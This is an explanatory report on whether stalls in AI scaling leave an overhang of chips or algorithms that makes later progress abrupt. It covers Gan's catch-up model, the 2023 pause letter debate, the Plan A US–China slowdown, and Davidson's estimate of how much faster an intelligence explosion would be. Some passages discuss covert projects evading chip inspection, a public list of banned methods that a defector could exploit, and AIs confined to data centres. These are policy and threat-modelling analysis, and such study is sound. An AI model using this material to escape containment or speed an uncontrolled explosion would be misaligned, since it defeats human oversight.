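# Stalls in AI scaling: which kinds leave an overhang that makes later progress abrupt

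## What is an overhang, and which stalls are being compared?

A stall in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period in which progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems, slows sharply or stops because something blocks one of its inputs. For example, a government could forbid large training runs, or investors could withdraw their money. An overhang is a stock of some input to AI development, such as computer chips or research ideas, that builds up unused during a stall and can be used quickly once the stall ends. Progress might then be faster than it was before the stall, leaving people less time to react to dangerous systems than if there had been no stall. Opponents of a pause in AI development often raise this objection.

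### The inputs to AI progress

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until it performs well on a large body of data. Training takes compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models, including the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity. AI companies split their compute between competing uses, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) groups into serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Developers also need algorithms (the methods that turn compute into capability), data, money and researchers.

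Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in *AI 2030* that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly continue until 2030, so a stall before then is not inevitable.

Researchers often combine the two most measurable inputs into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Tom Davidson used this formula in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how fast AI might go from useful to transformative. He measures compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

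Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of physical compute and algorithms whose efficiency is set at 1. A year later it has 500 units, and better algorithms reach the same result with a third of the compute, which raises their efficiency to 3. Its effective compute is now 500 × 3 = 1,500 units, a 15-fold rise. It would have been 300 units without the new chips, or 500 without the better algorithms.

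The example's fivefold yearly growth in training compute is the real rate for frontier language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The threefold gain from algorithms is cautious. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and calls the evidence shoddy.

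The formula has no separate term for money, but Davidson splits physical compute further into dollars spent and computing power per dollar. On Epoch AI's figures, training costs have grown 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Their product is about 5.2× a year, close to the observed growth in training compute. So most of that growth has come from higher spending, and a smaller part from better chips.

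The formula simplifies in two other ways that matter for stalls, one of which concerns data. Davidson's model leaves data out, while Ho counts better data as part of software progress and suspects that it accounts for much of that progress. On Ho's accounting, a data shortage would look like a slowdown in algorithms. It is clearer to treat data separately and use "algorithmic progress" only for better methods.

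The formula also treats its two factors as independent, and they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains (measured in logarithms) at 2023 levels of compute. That percentage is uncertain because they trained only small models and extrapolated a long way. But if the pattern holds for newer methods, a lab whose compute has stopped growing will gain less from new algorithms than past trends suggest, and some of those algorithms may deliver their full benefit only when compute grows again.

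### Competing definitions of overhang

The term "overhang" has no settled meaning. *Hardware overhang*, a 2018 page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses it to describe a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. Owners could then switch their chips to the new software, and the first powerful system would soon be one of many. If the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, the first system would be expensive and such systems would stay rare.

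Other writers stress different stocks. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies the term to cases where new algorithms suddenly use existing computers far better than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of only about 1,000. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for existing potential that AI had yet to tap. Newman notes that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, vast amounts of text were in digital form, and most office work had moved onto computers.

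Zach Stein-Perlman asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got conflicting answers. In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, he mainly advises avoiding the term or defining it at each use. If it must have one meaning, he suggests the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, he expresses this in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute.

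The most common answer among Stein-Perlman's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He doesn't find this concept useful because a very small computer would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so the claim means little until someone specifies the algorithms. He adds that forecasters should consider how much hardware a lab could use if it wanted to, for which the world's total supply is a poor guide. One commenter objected that the chance of being a few easy insights away from much cheaper AI is worth having a word for. It probably is, but undiscovered insights are not a stock of resources that anyone can use.

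In this report, an "overhang" is a stock of an input that built up unused during a stall and that developers can use quickly afterwards. This is broader than Stein-Perlman's candidate definition because it covers any input, including algorithms, rather than only training compute. It is narrower than Newman's usage, which includes the chip factories and digital text of 2022, because no stall in AI produced those.

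"Unused" means unused for frontier development. A chip used to serve customers during a training halt still counts as unused if its owner can switch it to training. This matters because few AI chips are idle at present. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab that wanted the rest would have to outbid its current users, and Newman reports that rental prices for four-year-old chips have begun to soar because demand exceeds supply.

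The older AI Impacts definition is still useful for a separate question, how many copies of a new model could run at once. Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. In a comment under *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader guesses that OpenAI trained its 2023 model GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that one copy runs on about eight. On those numbers, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. Davidson's milestones also take into account the compute needed to run AI. He counts AI as one that "could readily automate" a share of work only if it is capable enough and there is enough compute to replace everyone doing that work.

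Estimates of how many AI copies could run at once are large, rough and heavily dependent on method. A report by Jason Li, listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page in October 2026, estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* notes that dividing OpenAI's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain gives about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer than its own approach. Whatever the exact number, if chips pile up during a stall, they raise both the size of the largest possible training run and the number of copies of the resulting model that can run.

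### Four kinds of stall

Two questions separate the stalls: what does each one block, and what can keep growing in the meantime?

| Stall | What it blocks | What can keep growing |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Frontier training or research, by rule or by choice | Chips and data centres; algorithms too, if the halt leaves research free |
| Compute freeze | Growth in the amount of compute | Algorithms and data |
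| Investment bust | Funding for new chips and training runs | Little, though chips already bought lose their paying use and become available |
| Data shortage | The supply of useful training data | Compute and algorithms |

Real proposals and crises tend to mix these types. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. This is a training halt that is also designed to limit algorithmic progress. Plan A, another proposed deal between the two countries, would forbid very rapid progress driven by automated AI research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan also provides for destroying compute built after the deal if the deal breaks down, so the accumulated chips would not be available to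 use.

Unplanned stalls can also combine types. Newman mentions a ban on data centres, conflict affecting Taiwan's chip factories and a serious recession as events that could disrupt the current course. The first two would cause something like a compute freeze. A recession would begin as an investment bust and could gradually become a freeze as chip orders dried up. This probably wouldn't happen at once, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites that already have financing could keep opening well after new investment stopped.

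A slowdown in spending is also milder than a freeze. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of compute can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat, because each year's purchases add to the chips already installed.

### What "abrupt" can mean

People who say that progress would resume abruptly may have any of three things in mind.

The mildest form of abrupt progress is a faster rate. For example, work that took a year before the stall might take four months after it, with every intermediate step still happening. Faster progress that moves back towards the old trend is catch-up, and its speed depends on the size of the gap and how long labs need to close it. Progress can be alarmingly fast and still continuous. Davidson's model has a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Astral Codex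 Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also distinguishes fast, continuous progress from discontinuous progress.

A stronger claim is that progress jumps, meaning that several years' worth of progress at the old rate arrives at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

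This method needs adjusting for stalls. Suppose a two-year training halt ends and a lab immediately produces the model that the old trend predicted for that date. AI Impacts' calculation extends the old rate from the last data point, so if that point dates from before the halt, the discontinuity comes out as zero, even though two years of progress arrived in a day. The baseline for a stall should therefore be the level of capability on the day the stall ends. The thresholds also need rescaling. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, but ten years of growth at 5× a year multiplies training compute almost ten million times. In AI, a two-year jump, or 25-fold, would already be very large.

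"Abrupt" can also describe a sudden effect in the world, whether or not capability itself jumps. Newman recalls how quickly the World Wide Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name, because the computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. An AI model only slightly better than its predecessor could have a similarly sudden effect if it crossed a threshold of usefulness when millions of chips were already available to run it.

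All three affect warning time, the time between the first clear signs of a dangerous capability and its arrival. Suppose the signs appear when AI is one year of progress, at the old pace, from the dangerous level. At that pace, people have a year to respond. At three times the pace they have four months, and if a single jump passes both levels they have no time at all. The stall may have given them extra years beforehand, but Stein-Perlman argues that time is more valuable near the end, when more powerful models are available to study and it is clearer what they look like.

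### Conditions for an abrupt resumption

An overhang makes progress abrupt only if the stock of unused input grows or at least persists, developers can use it quickly, and a lack of that input was limiting progress.

A lab's stock of chips can keep growing during a training halt. In Gan's model, a lab's compute quadruples every year, so a lab that waits a year can retrace its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Stocks can also deteriorate, since chips age and research teams can break up if nobody pays them.

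Stein-Perlman looks most closely at how quickly labs can use what they have saved. He sets out two simple models of a lab that resumes training. In one, it jumps to where it would have been without the pause, and in the other, it continues at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. He expects the truth to be somewhere in between. He argues that a 10²⁸ FLOP training run would go better if the lab had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before. Progress also leads to further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and AI tools that speed up research, and a stalled lab misses some of that. How the stall ends matters too, because if a limit on training rises gradually, labs can't use everything they have saved at once.

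The effective-compute formula hides the last condition because it multiplies its inputs, so more of one always seems to make up for less of another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows why that can mislead. It models growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with 50% success. In the paper's model, this growth depends on training compute and algorithms, but long-run algorithmic progress itself depends on compute for experiments. A compute freeze would therefore also slow the algorithmic progress that is supposed to build up during the freeze. Similarly, chips that accumulate during a data shortage add little until new data arrive, and how far progress then moves depends on how much data there is.

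## How fast does progress catch up when a stall ends?

In a post for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two models at opposite extremes. In the resume model, a paused lab stays behind by the length of the pause, and in the catch-up model, it returns to where it would have been without the pause as soon as the pause ends.

If a leading lab pauses for six months while its rivals continue, it loses six months of its lead permanently under the resume model but only temporarily under the catch-up model.

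### Why a lab would catch up only partly

To choose between the models, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had done a training run of the same size in 2018, about five years early. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute accounts for most of the progress, and a lab with enough chips can jump ahead. If it would have been much weaker, the methods, data and know-how of the years in between mattered a great deal, and a lab that missed those years can't make up for them with chips alone. He also asks how much weaker a model from a 10²⁸ FLOP run done now would be than one from the same size run done in a few years.

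Stein-Perlman expects only a partial catch-up, mainly because a large run goes better after practice on a smaller one. The smaller run presumably shows which methods still work at scale, and it exposes faults while they are cheaper to fix. In the extreme case, a run far larger than any before it would waste almost all its compute. He doesn't think that extreme is right either, and he doesn't estimate how much the practice helps.

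AI progress also speeds up later progress by bringing in revenue and talent and by improving research tools. When people use a chatbot, its developer learns how they talk to it and what keeps them engaged, which helps too. How much of this a paused lab misses depends on what the pause forbids. If a rule stops only the release of new models, labs still learn from training them. Progress can have the opposite effect if frightening capabilities turn the public or governments against AI, and a lab that has paused won't have provoked that reaction. Stein-Perlman judges that these effects speed progress up on balance, which makes a full catch-up less likely.

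All this only places the answer somewhere between the two models. He doubts that history has a close analogue, meaning a technology whose main input kept growing until something external forced a pause. A mathematical model can at least show what the answer depends on.

### Gan's model of capability and compute

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* contains such a model. It covers a future period that begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the length of this period, 18 months at full speed, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The rate at which capability rises is

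dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| t | Time in months since the start of the period | 0 to 18 at full speed |
| F | Capability of the lab's best model | 0 at the start, 1 at the end |
| dF/dt | Capability gained per month | Rises as the period goes on |
| K | The lab's total compute | Doubles every 6 months |
| x | Share of that compute used for research on stronger models | 0.5 |
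| ε | How strongly research speed responds to research compute | 0.5 |
| φ(F) | Research productivity: the progress that a given research effort yields when the lab's own AI has capability F | Ten times higher at the end than at the start |

The product xK is research compute, and Gan calls (xK)^ε research capacity. With ε = 0.5, research capacity is the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Because compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve.

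The catch-up result comes from rearranging the equation:

dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt

The left side depends only on capability, so each step from one level to the next requires a fixed amount of research capacity, no matter when the lab takes it. The right side is the amount the lab can use in a short stretch of time, which grows with its compute. A lab that waits still needs the same total for the remaining steps, but it can use more research capacity each month.

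One unit is the research capacity the lab would use in the first 12 months at full speed. Since capacity doubles every year, the total used by month t is 2^(t/12) − 1 units. The whole 18-month period takes 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83 units.

Now suppose the lab stops its capability research at month z for δ months, while its compute keeps growing. It forgoes the capacity that it would have used in that time:

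C = 2^((z+δ)/12) − 2^(z/12)

It must make up this amount before it reaches any later milestone. If t₀ is the month in which a milestone would have arrived without the pause, and tₚ is the month in which it arrives with the pause, then

2^(tₚ/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + C

Gan writes the same formula with powers of e when comparing catastrophe risk with and without a pause. The shortfall, C, stops growing when the pause ends, but the lab's monthly capacity keeps growing. The shortfall therefore equals fewer and fewer months of work, and the lab's delay shrinks.

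### A worked example

Suppose the lab pauses for the first 12 months. It forgoes 2¹ − 2⁰ = 1 unit. Without the pause, the period would have ended when 2^(t/12) reached 2.83, at month 18. With the pause, it ends when 2^(t/12) reaches 3.83, at month 23.2. The lab therefore finishes 5.2 months late, having completed the whole period in the 11.2 months after it restarted.

The table also gives calculations from Gan's formula for longer pauses, all at the start of the period. The "second half" runs from F = 0.5 to F = 1.

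| Pause | Compute during the pause | Whole period after restart | Second half | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 months | 2.9 months | – |
| 12 months | Keeps growing | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | Keeps growing | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | Keeps growing | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 60 months | Keeps growing | 1.0 month | 0.2 months | 43.0 months |
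| 60 months | Stands still | 18 months | 2.9 months | 60 months |

Readers can check several of these numbers against published ones. Gan reports the 5.2-month delay. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on pauses agreed between countries, a country needs 18.0 months of full-speed development to finish if it starts without a pause, 11.24 months after a 12-month pause, and 6.52 months after a 24-month pause. In the same paper, a leading country that pauses for 36 months finishes at month 39.6, 3.6 months after it restarts.

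After the one-year pause, the lab reaches the end of the capability range 5.2 months late, having made up a little over half of the lost year. This falls between Stein-Perlman's resume model, which would put it 12 months late, and the catch-up model, which would put it on time. There is no jump, because capability still passes through every level. Research runs at twice its original speed when the lab restarts but only about 1.35 times by the end, so most of the saving comes early. The first half of the range takes 9.1 months instead of 15.1, while the second half, with the more powerful systems, is shortened by only about three and a half weeks.

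After a five-year pause, compute has grown 1,024-fold and research capacity 32-fold, so the lab covers the whole range in about a month and the second half in about a week. The most capable system still arrives 43 months later than it would have without the pause, because the lab had only 18 months of development to compress and can never make up more than that. A long pause delays the start of the period a lot but leaves very little time within it. Once the pause is a few years long, each further year roughly halves that time.

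If compute stays flat for those five years and then starts growing again, the period takes 18 months, the same as it would have taken without the pause. This matches the resume model exactly. If compute never grew again, the same development would take about 32 months. In Gan's equation, then, the length of a pause has no effect of its own on later speed. A long pause makes later progress abrupt only if compute grows during the pause, because nothing else in this model can grow.

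Progress through the second half of the capability range is also faster if the pause comes later. If the lab pauses for 12 months halfway up the range, the second half takes 1.5 months, compared with 2.1 after a pause at the start. Compute grows for an extra year in both cases, but after the early pause the lab gets through the first half faster and reaches the second only six months later than it would have without a pause. It therefore starts the second half with six months of extra compute growth, while the lab that paused halfway starts with twelve. The later pause also delays reaching the top of the range by more, 10.6 months instead of 5.2.

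How fast progress catches up also depends on what the lab may do during the stall. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. By Gan's formula, a six-week halt to all capability research at the start of the period would delay its end by about 15 days. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but a lab that keeps its researchers and experiments running should have much less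 to make up.

### The exponent and the growth of compute

Gan assumed the exponent of 0.5 rather than estimating it from data. The next table shows the calculation with other exponents, keeping the full-speed period at 18 months.

| Exponent | Effect of four times the research compute | Period after a 12-month pause | Period after a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Research 1.4 times as fast | 13.6 months | 3.9 months |
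| 0.5 | Research twice as fast | 11.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 1 | Research four times as fast | 8.8 months | About 2 days |

The choice of exponent changes the estimated catch-up time by a few months either way for a one-year pause, but for a five-year pause it makes the difference between about three months and about two days. This is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for a long stall, including the one-month figure.

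*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) provides a rough check on the exponent. It proposes limiting the share of their compute that AI companies use for capabilities research, and estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in its example would otherwise use 64%. In Gan's model, a cut from 64% to 15% at the start of the period delays its end by about six months with an exponent of 0.25, about nine with 0.5 and nearly twelve with 1. The estimate of about a year is therefore mild evidence against 0.25, the lowest value. It isn't independent evidence, though, because Larsen and Dean wrote for the AI Futures Project, and Gan's scenario also comes from that group's judgements.

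The 18-month period is one of those judgements. Gan notes that published forecasts for this period have medians from 9 to 18 months, with a tail of much slower outcomes, and reruns the scenario with a period of 36 months. In that case, a 12-month pause shortens the period to 26 months and a five-year pause shortens it to 3.4 months. The function φ(F), which represents how AI speeds up its own research, determines how the time divides between early and late milestones. It doesn't affect these totals because it cancels out of the calculation for the whole period.

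The result depends more on the assumption that compute grows regardless of the pause, which Gan lists among the model's limits. Other modellers make this assumption too. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses fixed growth of about 180% a year and defends it as reasonable over about two years if there is no market crash. At that rate, compute grows 2.8-fold each year, compared with fourfold in Gan's model. With the slower rate throughout, the period lasts 12.3 months after a one-year pause and 2.0 months after a five-year one.

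A pause could also weaken the reasons for buying chips. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends heavily on investment, that investment depends on momentum, and that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" in which only the steady improvement of chips continued. This forum post has no model behind it, but its claim is easy to put into Gan's. Suppose a lab's compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar during the pause, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49 times a year, and returns to Gan's rate afterwards. The period then takes 15.9 months after a one-year pause and 8.9 months after a five-year pause, so the five-year pause still leaves an overhang, though a far smaller one.

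Gan's growth assumption is fairly safe for a short pause but doubtful for a long one. Data centres that are already funded could keep compute growing through a one-year halt. Five years of fourfold annual growth would require investors to keep buying enormous numbers of chips that nobody could use to train better models. They might do so if existing models brought in enough revenue.

The model may also understate the speed of a restart. The pause in Gan's model stops all capabilities research, so nobody finds better methods during it. If a rule stopped only large training runs, researchers could keep improving algorithms, and labs would restart with better algorithms as well as more chips.

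### Steps that more chips cannot shorten

Gan's equation lets compute replace time without limit. In practice, some work takes a fixed number of weeks no matter how many chips a lab has, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish or finding out how a model behaves with real users. These steps matter little over a year of development, but they become important when the calculation shortens it to a month.

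Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland similarly estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't surprising.

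A wait like this would matter more after a long stall. If the lab in the five-year pause example must do its research with the model it had 60 days earlier, it can use only the pre-pause model for the first two months. Its research is then less productive than in Gan's basic equation. Adding the lag to the equation lengthens the whole period from one month to about 2.3 months, which is still far less than the original 18.

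Learning to judge research may be slower still. ronbodkin separates two skills that an AI researcher needs. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which the AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The other is telling whether a better test score reflects real usefulness, which is hard to measure and needs real-world trials. The model's forecast for AI that outperforms top experts is June 2027 if AI systems improve at both skills equally fast, and February 2029 if they improve at the second only a sixth as fast. This 20-month delay is longer than Gan's whole period. If progress does depend on a skill of this kind, a stock of idle chips would do little to speed it up.

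Lost experience also slows catch-up, but Gan's model omits it by assuming that a lab restarts with the same research productivity it had when it stopped. The formula can still be used to calculate how large a loss would cancel the growth in research capacity. Capacity doubles during a one-year pause, so if productivity halved permanently, for example because the lab's best researchers left, the period would again take 18 months. That seems possible for a lab that fell apart, but not for one that kept its staff. After a five-year pause with unchanged compute growth, productivity would have to fall 32-fold, which is hard to believe of a lab that still had its old models and records.

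The need for experience probably also slows a long catch-up by limiting how much a lab can scale up in a single step. After five years of Gan's growth, a lab could attempt a training run about a thousand times larger than any it had done before. If Stein-Perlman is right about the value of practice, it would do better to work up to that size. If it increased its runs tenfold at a time and each run took two months, it would need three runs, or six months, to use its new compute, however many chips it had. That is much longer than the one month in Gan's formula, but only a third of the time the same development would have taken without the pause.

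## What builds up when training is halted but chips are still made?

In Gan's model, waiting makes later progress faster only if compute grows in the meantime. A training halt is the stall most likely to meet this condition, because a rule against large training runs doesn't by itself stop chip production.

Suppose governments forbid any training run larger than the largest one so far. Chip factories stay open, and the world's stock of AI compute grows fivefold a year, about as fast as training compute has grown since 2020. Companies use the new chips to serve customers with existing models. After three years the stock is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as large, but the largest training run is no larger than before. If the governments then lift the rule, a lab that has kept its share of the stock can move chips from serving customers to training and attempt a run 125 times as large as any before it.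 It could instead run 125 times as many copies of the old model and use them for research.

Switching chips from serving customers to training takes some effort. Large training runs need chips joined by very fast networks, and many of the chips that serve customers may sit in smaller, scattered sites. The lab also gives up the revenue those chips were earning. These obstacles might delay the switch by weeks or months, which is short compared with three years of growth.

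### The 2023 debate about a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab agreed, but the letter started a long argument about whether a pause would make AI safer.

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would create an overhang. Hardware would keep improving, so developers could afterwards move quickly to models far stronger than any yet studied. She preferred gradual progress, in which researchers can learn from each model before the next one arrives. She also expected a pause to leave safety researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on, and to push some development into countries with looser rules.

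Stein-Perlman accepted that chips would accumulate, but he expected progress to catch up only partly, so the jump would be smaller than people feared. Ending the pause gradually would make it smaller still.

The overhang grows with the length of the pause. If compute grows fivefold a year, labs end a six-month pause with about 2.2 times as much as they had at the start. That is a much smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the overhang was a weak objection to the pause that the letter requested, though it is a much stronger objection to a pause of several years.

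### Plan A

The argument came up again in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown of about ten years. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario that recommends a course of action called Plan A. The AI Futures Project expects that without government action, developers would build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in 2030. Under Plan A, they build it in 2040.

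Under Plan A, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives the project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level would then spend years on safety research inside data centres they can't leave.

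This is only partly a training halt. Companies may still train larger models that stay below the ceiling, and most of the improvement is meant to come from compute. The governments hold back new algorithms and, later, capability. But compute keeps growing throughout, and any chip that the ceiling keeps out of frontier development is part of the overhang.

The AI Futures Project let compute grow in its scenario partly because chips are easier to police than ideas. A secret project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. In an online discussion, the AI Futures Project explained that the scenario gives a covert Chinese project the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those go to AI research. If progress depends mainly on compute, the covert project falls far behind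 the legal ones.

Alexander also explains that the authors don't want to go more slowly because they expect the agreement would eventually collapse, as arms-control agreements have. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training runs possible in much smaller data centres, which inspectors might miss. Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the authors rejected Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI research, because they feared that it too would collapse.

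But an agreement that may collapse is also the kind for which an overhang matters most. Governments that end a halt on purpose can raise the limit in steps, whereas a collapse could free all the accumulated compute at once, when nobody is prepared.

### Davidson's arithmetic

Tom Davidson makes this objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in the same month by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Plan A is meant to prevent a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson compares the growing stock of compute to dry wood piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. The plan keeps the fire out, but if the fire gets in, the wood will make it spread much faster.

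The calculation starts from a supplement to the scenario, in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), from 2030 to 2033. Growth then slows to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, and Davidson uses the middle value, 0.2.

- By the start of 2033: 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 100 times the compute of 2030.
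- By 2040: one more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2, which adds 1.9. The total is 4.0 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times.

Davidson then uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two such steps and a 10,000-fold increase is four:

5² = 25 times faster in 2033

5⁴ = 625, or about 600 times faster in 2040

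If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These results depend heavily on the factor of five. In Gan's model, a fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7 (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The table repeats the calculation with Gan's exponent of 0.5 and with the lowest exponent tried earlier.

| Exponent | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | A one-year explosion in 2033 | A one-year explosion in 2040 |
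|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 times | 10 times | 115 days | 37 days |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| 0.7 (Davidson) | 25 times | 625 times | 15 days | 14 hours |

With an exponent of 0.5, the explosion is 10 times faster in 2033 and 100 times faster in 2040. The 2040 figure is still alarming, but it is only a sixth of Davidson's. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI that does its own research, and it may not stay constant over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which is far outside anyone's experience.

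The growth rate after 2034 matters about as much. If compute grows at the lowest rate in the supplement's range, the total by 2040 is about 2,500 times and Davidson's method gives a speed-up of about 240. At the highest rate, the total is about 40,000 times and the speed-up is about 1,600.

A low exponent would weaken Davidson's objection, but it would also weaken the case for Plan A. The secret project with 500,000 chips has about a 200th of the compute that goes to legal AI research in 2029. It would work about 40 times more slowly than legal research with an exponent of 0.7, about 14 times more slowly with 0.5, and less than four times more slowly with 0.25. If extra compute speeds up research less, the overhang is therefore less of a concern and secret projects are more of one.

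The one-year starting point is only an illustration, and the range of possible speeds is wide even without an overhang. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that, with compute held constant, there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into a year or less, and about a 20% chance that it would fit at least ten years of progress into that time.

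Davidson thinks the extra compute would do the most harm if it started an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. AI research in 2030 might need so many experiments that a shortage of chips would hold it back. A hundred times more chips might remove that shortage and start an explosion. By contrast, someone who thinks an ordinary explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone has little reason to care whether more chips would speed it up.

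As compute grows, more companies and countries could also start such an explosion, which makes the halt less stable. A government that believes a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week has a reason to break the agreement first.

### Algorithms that are published but banned

In Davidson's critique, banned algorithms build up alongside chips. Under Plan A, companies may still look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find. The group of countries that runs the agreement, called the Consortium, then decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Over the years, this would produce a public collection of banned methods, and a country or company that broke the agreement could adopt all of them almost immediately.

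It is hard to say how large this collection would become. The AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage research into algorithms, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can read about, and regards this as an advantage of the plan. However, according to a comment in the same discussion, co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that openness alone won't be enough and that most of the slowing must come from regulation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that regulators would ban only "egregiously dangerous" research and would make the evidence for each ban public.

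So the list of banned methods might be short, but it would contain the most powerful ones. A potential defector could also use the public evidence to decide which methods to try first.

Suppose the banned methods together make compute ten times more effective. Ho's best guess is that ordinary algorithmic progress achieves this in about a year. If a tenfold gain in efficiency speeds up research as much as a tenfold gain in compute, Davidson's 25-fold speed-up in 2033 becomes 125-fold. The stocks of chips and methods may also reinforce each other, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements deliver their full benefit only at large scale. A country that defects from Plan A would have enough chips to work at that scale.

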